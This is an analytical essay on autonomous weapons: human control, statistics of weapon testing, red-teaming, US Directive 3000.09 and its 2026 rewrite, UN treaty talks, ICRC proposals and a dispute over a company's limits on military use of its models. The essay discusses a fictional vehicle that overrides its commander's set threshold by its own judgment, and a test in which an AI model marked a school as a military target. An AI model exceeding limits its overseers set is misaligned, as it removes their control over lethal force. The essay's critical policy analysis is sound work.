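Many governments have endorsed meaningful human control, and critics suspect this is because it commits them to little. One government could say that a commander who activates a weapon for a week is in control, while another could insist that a person approve every shot, and both could sign the same treaty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that lawmakers and designers can't derive rules from the phrase alone. But their own account doesn't specify whose reasons a weapon has to track. These could be the operator's, the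 designers' or the lawmakers', so people who accept the account can still disagree about a particular weapon.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that some ambiguity in the phrase "meaningful human control" was useful, because it let states discuss the role of people without first agreeing on where automation ends and autonomy begins. They concede that the phrase still needs to be defined more precisely. Article 36 (2016), the group that introduced it, lists four elements of such control: predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. It does not claim to settle how much of each is enough.

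Other parts of the law of war also use broad words, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm. Decades of military manuals and some court judgments help clarify those words, but this phrase lacks that support. The phrase could still state the purpose of a treaty whose other articles set limits that are easier to check, such as a maximum time of operation. Without such articles, the objection seems right.

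### Meaningful human command

The UN expert group has since moved to the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Hepworth and colleagues would drop the emphasis on control. They argue that an army gains little from a fast autonomous machine if a person has to keep intervening, and that an enemy will cut the link anyway. They also say that meaningful human control has no agreed definition, although they report that existing definitions share four elements much like those Article 36 lists.

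Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative, meaningful human command, which would treat machines the way many Western armies treat junior officers. A commander states a mission's purpose, its limits and the risks she will accept, and her subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues credit the term to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed that commanders give machines instructions in advance, as patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak.

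In one fictional example, a ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and he chooses one with partial cover. He tells it to put concealment ahead of speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for his approval. He approves when he learns of it, and the soldier arrives at the hospital.

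The proposal accounts for jamming by requiring the commander to state his priorities before the link fails. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to a machine, and that a machine is more likely to misinterpret an order in a more complex setting. To address these problems, they propose training for human-machine teams and constraints on the machine's choices. But an army gives a lieutenant freedom partly because she can recognise an unlawful order and has to answer for what she does, and training a machine does not give it that responsibility.

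Boundaries, time limits and fail-safes are also alternatives to constant human intervention or delegated judgement. They keep working without a radio link, provided that the machine has no authority to override them. In the story, the vehicle exceeded its commander's threshold because it could not reach him and judged that the mission mattered more. That was sensible for an ambulance, but an armed drone with the same freedom could cross a boundary around a village whenever its messages failed to get through.

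## Testing whether a weapon will do what was meant

A commander who decides where a drone may search, and for how long, needs to know how often it attacks the wrong thing. Testers can estimate this, but only for conditions like those they tried and for the kinds of mistakes they thought to count.

### Meeting the specification and meeting the intent

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, the written description of what it must do. They validate it by checking that the specification describes what the users need. The Patriot computer that labelled a British Tornado as a missile in 2003 would probably have passed verification, because the aircraft fit its criteria for a missile. The RAF's inquiry objected to those criteria, which is a matter of validation.

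A trained classifier can meet its specification in a way nobody intended. Suppose an air force requires a program to identify the vehicle correctly in 95% of a standard set of radar pictures. The best-known set, MSTAR, shows ten types of military vehicle, and good programs now score about 99% on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, erased a large square around the vehicle in every training and test picture, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A program trained on these pictures still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, when guessing would have given 10%. The ground in the training and test pictures was similar enough to help identify the vehicle. Another program that saw only the vehicle scored 98.5%, so the vehicle alone is enough for a high score. The standard test can't show whether a program relies on the vehicle or the ground.

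Specifications are even harder to write for systems that plan their own actions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that established testing methods assume people can specify the relevant behaviour and derive test cases from it. Software told to "stop any tanks that try to cross" plans the drones' tasks while it is running, so testers have no fixed list of actions to check. They also have to examine each plan's steps, because an unsafe plan can lead to an answer that looks acceptable.

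### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers run a weapon n times and it never attacks the wrong object. It may be a very safe weapon, or they may have been lucky. If p is the true chance of failure in each trial, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p would have to be for a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

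p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Testers can use the number of trials and failures to calculate a 95% upper bound on a weapon's failure rate. The bound is 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. A single failure in those 3,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. A weapon that actually fails once in 1,000 trials on average would get through 3,000 without a failure only about one time in twenty. This is different from saying that a weapon that passes has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

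Many tests are far smaller. In the RAF's 2005 trials of Brimstone, 21 of 22 missiles hit, which is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 20%. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tests the recognition of camouflaged military vehicles, but it has only 69 pictures of multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several types of sensor. Even a perfect score on those pictures would be compatible with an error rate of about 4%.

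The trials also have to include civilian vehicles that the weapon could attack by mistake. Flying a drone 3,000 times against lone tanks measures how often it misses tanks, but not how often it attacks tractors. That also depends on how many tractors are nearby. A drone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking each civilian vehicle it passes has about a 39% chance of attacking at least one if it passes 500.

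### Why the trials have to resemble use

The formula assumes that trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make the same result more likely in the next trial. Ten video frames of the same lorry are closer to one trial than to ten. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose image classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine. It classified 81% correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third. Someone who had seen only the two higher scores would have expected a similar score on the next video. For predicting performance in a new place, the 289 pictures are closer to a sample of three.

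The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Testers have to sample those conditions because they can't try every possible image. Even for small greyscale images, 128 by 128 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has more than 39,000 digits. Testers can sample weather and terrain fairly well, because neither changes in response to the weapon.

An enemy does respond, and can make a rare failure common. Suppose a drone fails whenever a tank carries branches in a certain arrangement, and one tank in 10,000 carries them that way. The drone has about a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, and the bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate is then correct for tanks like those in the trials. But if the enemy notices which tank survived, it can copy that tank's branches onto all the others without understanding the classifier, and the drone will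 then fail every time.

Testers can look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means asking people to try to defeat the system, as the American marines did when they hid under a cardboard box. Red-teaming can reveal failures that random trials would almost never include, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. If a red team finds nothing, the weapon may be robust, or the team may have missed a weakness that a more inventive enemy would find.

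### The Air Force experiment of 2021

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that failed when conditions changed. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When it received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his remarks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) relayed the story that December.

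The 90% was the program's own confidence in its answers, not a measured accuracy, so the two figures don't show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. If only the cases the program was unsure about had gone to a person, no one would have checked many of its mistakes.

The published account doesn't give the number of trials, the program's name or its accuracy under the original conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at the same time, so outsiders can't tell which change made the program perform worse. Simpson blamed the training data, and he didn't think the result was a reason to stop developing such programs.

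### Tests published since then

Shaya separated some of these causes in a test on radar pictures of 40 models of civilian vehicle. When the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, the program named 57% of the vehicles correctly. At 30 degrees the figure was 39%, and at 45 degrees it was 26%, although every version had the same amount of training data. The tasks differ, so the last figure's closeness to Simpson's 25% is a coincidence, but the result makes it plausible that a change of angle alone could lower accuracy that much.

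A change of location reduced accuracy just as much. A program that scored 97% in the places where it had trained scored 23% in new ones. Hiding the surroundings raised this to 31%, so the unfamiliar ground had caused some of the errors. Another program, trained beforehand on about 180,000 radar images, scored only 17% in the new places. The programs had to tell apart 40 vehicle models, which is harder than telling a tank from a car, so these figures don't predict how often a weapon would attack the wrong vehicle. But *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, reports that programs often do worse when the angle, the target's configuration or the sensor changes.

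Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI, asked general-purpose models to mark military targets in satellite pictures of Minab, Iran, where a US strike hit a primary school in February 2026. The pictures showed a wall between the school and a military compound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that models also misidentified ambulances and surrendering soldiers. None of these models is a weapon, and the test doesn't show that any of them played a part in the strike. The 69% comes from repeated trials on pictures of one school, so it is not an error rate for schools in general.

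### Alignment as part of readiness

The Pentagon has long rated new technology on a scale of readiness from 1, when someone has observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has proved itself in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A program could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training examples. They would add five criteria, and a system would have to reach a minimum on each:

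- alignment with what commanders intend
- evidence from testing that justifies confidence
- oversight throughout the system's life
- suitable data
- trained users

Alignment here means that the system's objectives and behaviour agree with commanders' goals, ethical limits and the rules of engagement. For example, an aligned loitering munition respects no-strike zones and cease-fires and doesn't look for targets beyond its authorisation. To test for alignment, experts would put the system through many scenarios and try to provoke a forbidden action. The system would fail the test if it ever took one.

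Browne and Bailey concede that complete assurance of alignment is "arguably impossible", especially in an open-ended environment. They suggest a threshold instead, such as extensive testing without violating certain constraints. If "extensive" means 500 independent scenarios, a clean record is still consistent with a violation rate of 0.6%. The list of constraints is also a specification, so it can be incomplete. A munition could avoid every no-strike zone on its map and still attack a bus outside them.

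Another proposed method is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has some property, for instance that it will not fire unless it classifies the target as hostile with more than 99% confidence. Such a proof doesn't guarantee that the target is actually hostile, so it would offer little protection with a program like the one Simpson described, whose confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

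Even so, the assessment would be useful, because someone would have to write down what nobody had tested before the weapon went into service. Browne and Bailey accept that this takes time and favour caution. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the opposite view in January 2026, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He could be right about a particular system, but weighing the two risks requires some estimate of how imperfect its alignment is.

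Browne and Bailey want independent evaluators to make that estimate, since developers tend to be optimistic about their own work. According to Lebanon24, which relays a report by Responsible Statecraft, the government cut the authorised civilian staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 126 to 30 and took 25 years of its annual reports off public view. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports and identify American weaknesses. That is a real danger, but removing the reports also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the tests found.

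### Changes after approval

A test result applies to the version tested. Retraining a classifier can change its answers even for objects the developers didn't mean the update to affect. Shaya found this when he gave a program pictures of most vehicles from a new angle but left a few out. With a 45-degree gap between the old and new angles, the program correctly named the omitted vehicles 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it had no pictures of any vehicle from the new angle. It mostly mistook them for vehicles it had seen from that angle. An update that added overhead pictures of tanks but not tractors might therefore make a drone more likely to attack a tractor.

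Developers can rerun their old tests automatically after each update. This shows whether the program has got worse on the old test pictures, but those pictures become less informative if developers keep adjusting the program until it passes. A weapon that kept learning in the field would be even harder to test, because each copy could end up different from the version the testers approved. It is safer to keep the program's weights fixed in service, collect new data, and retrain and retest the program before sending it back.

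War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* argues that "test now, deploy forever" no longer works for generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires adopting the newest such models within 30 days of release. Running 3,000 trials in that time would mean 100 a day, which is easy in a simulation but hard on a test range.

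Monitoring a weapon after deployment can reveal failures that the tests missed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including programs that identify targets. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reports. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small share of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

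### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't prescribe a method, and states don't have to publish the results. According to the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, reviewers consider the weapon's normal expected use, not every possible misuse. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons anyway.

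Lawyers can judge a rifle largely from its design, because whether it hits a soldier or a civilian depends on the person who aims it. With a weapon that selects its own targets, they also need to know how often it selects the wrong ones, and that depends on where it operates. Reviewers might reasonably approve a drone for use against warships in open water and forbid its use near a port. The commander still has to judge each attack, because the reviewers can't know who will be in the area that day.

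A larger warhead plainly calls for another legal review, but it is less clear when changed software counts as a new weapon. A retrained classifier may look like a routine update because no visible part of the weapon has changed, yet it can alter what the weapon attacks. If any update that could do this required a new review, most retraining would require one, and lawyers would have to keep pace with software developers.

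### The comparison with human shooters

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that no army tests its soldiers this way. A recruit typically qualifies with a few dozen shots on a rifle range, and no army runs him through 3,000 encounters to count the civilians he would shoot. If Arkin is right that a machine only has to do better than soldiers, a stricter standard could lead to more deaths.

Comparing the machine with what it replaces is sensible, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect users to compare results with AI to results before it was introduced. In the available figures, people do better. Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Newer versions may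 do better, and a fair comparison would also need the analysts' score in the same weather. But the analysts got 16% wrong, so an error limit of 1 in 1,000 would require the machine to be far more accurate than they were.

There are still good reasons to test a machine more than a person. Someone who can recognise a tank from the side can usually recognise it from above, so a short test of a person reveals more than the same test of a classifier. A flaw in a classifier, or in the rules of Arkin's governor, is also present in every copy. People also have to pass tests for demanding jobs. Browne and Bailey, who point out that pilots need certification on each new system, would require the same of AI operators.

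The comparison therefore supports judging the machine relative to soldiers, but not exempting it from testing. Nobody has yet run a side-by-side trial, which would need to include scenes in which someone tries to deceive both the machine and the soldiers.

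## The rules that states and companies have set

A test protects people only if someone must run it and someone must act on a bad result. National rules impose most of these duties on armed forces. The United States has published unusually detailed rules, while most governments are still arguing about an international treaty.

### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, notes that the department kept this phrase from the 2012 version and has made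 it the centrepiece of the American position at the UN.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so the phrase is as open to different readings as "meaningful human control". This lets the department supervise a ship's gun and a circling drone differently, but an officer can't tell from the directive whether a particular arrangement is good enough.

Other parts of the directive hold weapons more strictly to human intent. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The glossary defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. It lists decoys, coding errors and jamming among the possible causes of a "failure". So a missile that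 follows a flare has failed by the directive's standard, even if every part worked as designed.

The department aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, but it doesn't require that they never happen. One of its under secretaries sets the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The testing rules address several weaknesses that make a clean test record misleading. Testers must use realistic conditions, with an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. After a software change, they must check that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. They must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in service. But the directive doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum error rate, so one programme could stop after 300 clean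 trials and another after 3,000.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three each time. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. As with legal reviews, someone has to judge whether retraining a classifier is a big enough change to require one.

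Many weapons are exempt. If American forces used the weapons below, the directive would probably treat them as follows.

| Weapon | Probable category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile fired at one bomber | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against objects | No |
| Loitering munition searching an area for any listed radar | Autonomous | Yes |
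| Sentry gun that fires at people without approval | Autonomous; the exemption for local defence covers only objects | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mine | Outside the directive | No |

The missile's category depends on how pilots use it. The directive counts a fire-and-forget homing munition as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A pilot who fires at a lone bomber easily meets this condition, but one who fires toward three aircraft after identifying only one does not. Officials decide the category years before either shot, so they can't detect this difference in their review, because it depends on the pilot's training and orders.

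The directive also counts a particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group", which an operator can select, but it treats a model of tank as a general class. A radar-guided Brimstone salvo would therefore be semi-autonomous if the crew had picked out one column of armour, but autonomous if they had sent it to attack any armour in a strip of desert.

This makes the boundary easy to cross. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but that the Pentagon fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The directive requires commanders to get senior approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. But changing an order is quicker than changing hardware, and the deputy secretary of defense can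 waive the whole review for urgent military need.

Critics have found other gaps. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense. It doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border forces. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that the directive allows exports under existing procedures, although the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country.

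The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out. Its effect therefore depends on how strict the reviewers are, which outsiders can't judge. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly refused to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review or say whether they had approved any.

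### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House blames earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system.

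The memorandum therefore keeps human control as an aim, and the dispute is mostly about how much checking the Pentagon can drop to move faster. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026) that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risk if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators.

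The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. Its deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build autonomous and robotic forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". That process includes two rounds of senior review.

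Congress may write some of the rules into law, which a defense secretary could not then change alone. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. It keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies what a system must have:

- supervision by a human operator
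- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also create a collection of reports on failures and near misses, and forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

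Some of these requirements would be hard to meet. Read strictly, the first two would rule out a drone that selects its own target after jamming has cut its link, though this ability is what makes such drones attractive. Developers of a trained classifier would also struggle to record its "logic", because nobody can read a rule from its weights. The draft would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for realistic trials, although the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

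The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It passed by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate had failed to open debate on its bill eight days earlier. In mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass one by 3 January 2027. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate draft, is in line to chair the committee after that, so similar language could return.

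### The treaty talks of 2026

Other governments describe the human role in different words. The Cove reports that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for meaningful human control. A treaty would have to replace or reconcile these phrases.

The UN's expert group seemed to have laid the groundwork for an international instrument when it adopted its report by consensus in September 2026. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and sets out "elements for an instrument", as quoted by Human Rights Watch (2026). According to Anews, the group did not determine whether that instrument would be legally binding. This probably made the consensus possible, because a state could accept the elements without promising to obey them.

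In October the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with the support of 163 states. The resolution was not binding. The decision on whether to negotiate lay with the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who act by consensus, so any one of them could block it. At least 35 of the states that supported the resolution are not parties and could not take part in that decision.

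The parties held their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The Greek news site Infocom reports that delegates argued for hours over a few words before finishing early on 21 November. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to these weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

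Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews. Moving from discussing an instrument to "elaborating" one is progress, but it doesn't require any army to change a weapon, and the same consensus rule will apply in 2028.

### Where states stand, and why

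About 100 states wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 during the conference, and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported more than 100. These states and the campaigners argue that general principles leave too much to the army using the weapon, and that rules will be harder to agree on once many armies depend on such weapons.

Infocom names the United States, Russia and Israel among the large arms producers that opposed the proposal. Governments on that side generally hold that the existing law of war is sufficient. The United States may also expect a treaty to restrain only the states that comply with it, since the American memorandum claims that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

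Russia also objected to the rules of the meeting, and diplomats told reporters that this had led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing protocols.

Israel makes loitering munitions, such as the Harpy, that can find and attack targets on their own, so a treaty could restrict weapons it already sells. This is a plausible reason for its opposition, but Israel did not give it at the conference, as far as these press accounts show.

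China's position is harder to classify, and Infocom does not list the country among the opponents. In a 2018 paper to the expert group, China listed five features of the weapons that concerned it, including that they cannot be stopped once started and that they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban limited to weapons with all five features would exclude almost every weapon that an army would want to buy, including a drone with fixed software and an off switch.

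Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, LB.ua reports. It is also one of the countries developing autonomous drones fastest. It can do both if the protocol allows drones that finish an attack a person has approved, which is how Ukraine's defence ministry describes its own. Supporting a protocol would be harder to reconcile with using the drones Ukraine has reportedly tested in Crimea, which select targets themselves.

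If the talks fail again, supporters could negotiate elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where no single state can block a vote. Governments took a similar route in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines through a treaty negotiated outside the convention. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined, but the treaty still changed what many other armies buy and use. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those four states, however, would leave out several of the leading developers of such weapons.

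### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover any whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whether because of their design or the way an army uses them. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also proposed banning their use where civilians are present and requiring that a human be able to step in.

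The ban on targeting people is the easier one to apply, because people choose a weapon's target profile. It would prohibit a sentry gun that fires at human shapes without approval. It would also prohibit sending a drone to kill everyone in an area, as a Ukrainian manufacturer says his drones did near Bakhmut. American rules would allow either after a senior review. The ban would not affect the heat-seeking missile, because its profile describes a hot engine, even though the missile may kill a bomber's crew.

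Most pictures used to train a classifier to recognise motorcycles almost certainly include riders, so the classifier may learn to recognise the rider as much as the motorcycle. The makers of a weapon that uses this classifier could still sincerely describe the weapon as anti-vehicle. Inspectors would have to test its response to parked motorcycles and to people on foot to find out what it attacks.

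This ban would also prohibit some uses that may be lawful now, such as an autonomous sentry gun in the Korean demilitarized zone. The ICRC believes the danger to wounded or surrendering soldiers outweighs the loss of these uses.

### Whether a ban on unpredictable weapons can work

"Unpredictable" can mean several things, and whether a weapon counts as unpredictable depends on which meaning is used. A heat-seeking missile responds predictably to a given signal, but the pilot still can't be sure what it will hit.

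If the ban required a pilot to know exactly what her missile would hit, it would prohibit nearly every homing weapon of the past 80 years, and no major power would sign it. Requiring only that the same signal always produce the same response would prohibit very little, because a trained classifier with fixed weights gives the same picture the same score every time, even when it mistakes a combine harvester for a tank. Only weapons that keep learning in the field or include some randomness would clearly be banned.

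A more useful standard would ask whether the user can put a reliable limit on the chance of hitting something she didn't intend. For the missile, that chance is roughly

P = q × s

- P is the chance that the missile hits an airliner.
- q is the chance that an airliner is where the seeker could pick it up.
- s is the chance that the missile turns to the airliner if it is there.

Suppose s is one half. Over a closed stretch of sea, an airliner might stray into view in one firing out of 500, which makes P one in 1,000. Near a busy airport, an airliner might be in view in one firing out of five, which makes P one in ten. If a treaty limited P to one in 100, the same missile would be lawful over the sea and unlawful near the airport. The ban would then apply to uses of the missile, so no inspector could decide whether a use was lawful by examining the missile alone. The ICRC's wording allows for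 this, because it covers how an army uses a weapon as well as the weapon's design.

A flare makes a missile's flight much harder to predict, but a missile that chases a flare over empty sea usually harms nobody. The ban therefore needs to address uncertainty about which people and objects the weapon might hit, not every uncertainty about its path.

It is much harder to estimate s for a trained classifier, because the error rate can change sharply in a new place, as it did in the videos from Ukraine. The ICRC's other two words, "understand" and "explain", are useful here because they distinguish a missile known to follow heat from a classifier whose rule nobody knows. A treaty could require developers to show that s stays below some limit in tests that resemble the conditions of use, and forbid the weapon wherever they lack this evidence.

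Opponents can reply, largely correctly, that the law already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, so the ban on unpredictable weapons would restrict commanders little more than the law does now. The ban could still require evidence beforehand, which no general principle does. Checking compliance is the harder problem, because armies keep their test results secret, and a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that does not by a few lines of software. Without inspection or reporting, each state would judge its own weapons, much as the Pentagon does now.

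### Limits set by a company

A company can also restrict what armed forces do with its technology, through contracts or by training its AI models to refuse certain requests. Armed forces increasingly buy general-purpose models from companies that also serve the public, and some of those companies have their own views about weapons.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use". Because Directive 3000.09 prohibits no particular weapon, lawful use could include a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the directive's reviews. Anthropic's terms were narrower, with safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon proposed contract changes that would have removed these safeguards, and Anthropic refused. Liang writes that the Pentagon responded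 in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

The June memorandum made the government's position a general policy. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. In a law firm's analysis, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026) read this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Council on Foreign Relations links the clause directly to the Anthropic dispute, according to a summary from Fudan University.

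As the memorandum presents it, the government's case rests on the chain of command. Voters choose a president, who directs the armed forces, and a company's managers have no place in that chain. There is also a practical danger that soldiers relying on a model could die if its supplier switched it off during a battle.

The second argument is strong against a remote switch but weaker against a restriction that both sides agree on before delivery. A manufacturer that sells a lorry with a maximum load isn't interfering with command, and soldiers can plan around the limit. Anthropic's safeguard could work the same way if the company's reason for it is that the model isn't reliable enough to choose targets. The developer usually knows more than the buyer about how its model fails. The comparison fits less well if the reason is moral, because the company is then deciding which lawful attacks its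 customer may carry out.

The memorandum is also unclear about refusals that a company trains into a model. A model that refuses to plan an attack on a hospital arguably prevents a use, but that use is unlawful, and the memorandum requires AI to operate within the law. A model that refuses every request to select a target without human approval would also block some lawful uses. The Pentagon could ask for a version without that refusal or retrain an open model itself.

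A company's limits on the use of its model protect people only while the customer needs that company. The memorandum directs agencies to buy from several suppliers, so if one refuses, another can take the contract. A rule in a directive or a treaty would apply whichever company supplied the model, but the Pentagon's 2023 directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the UN talks have not produced a ban.
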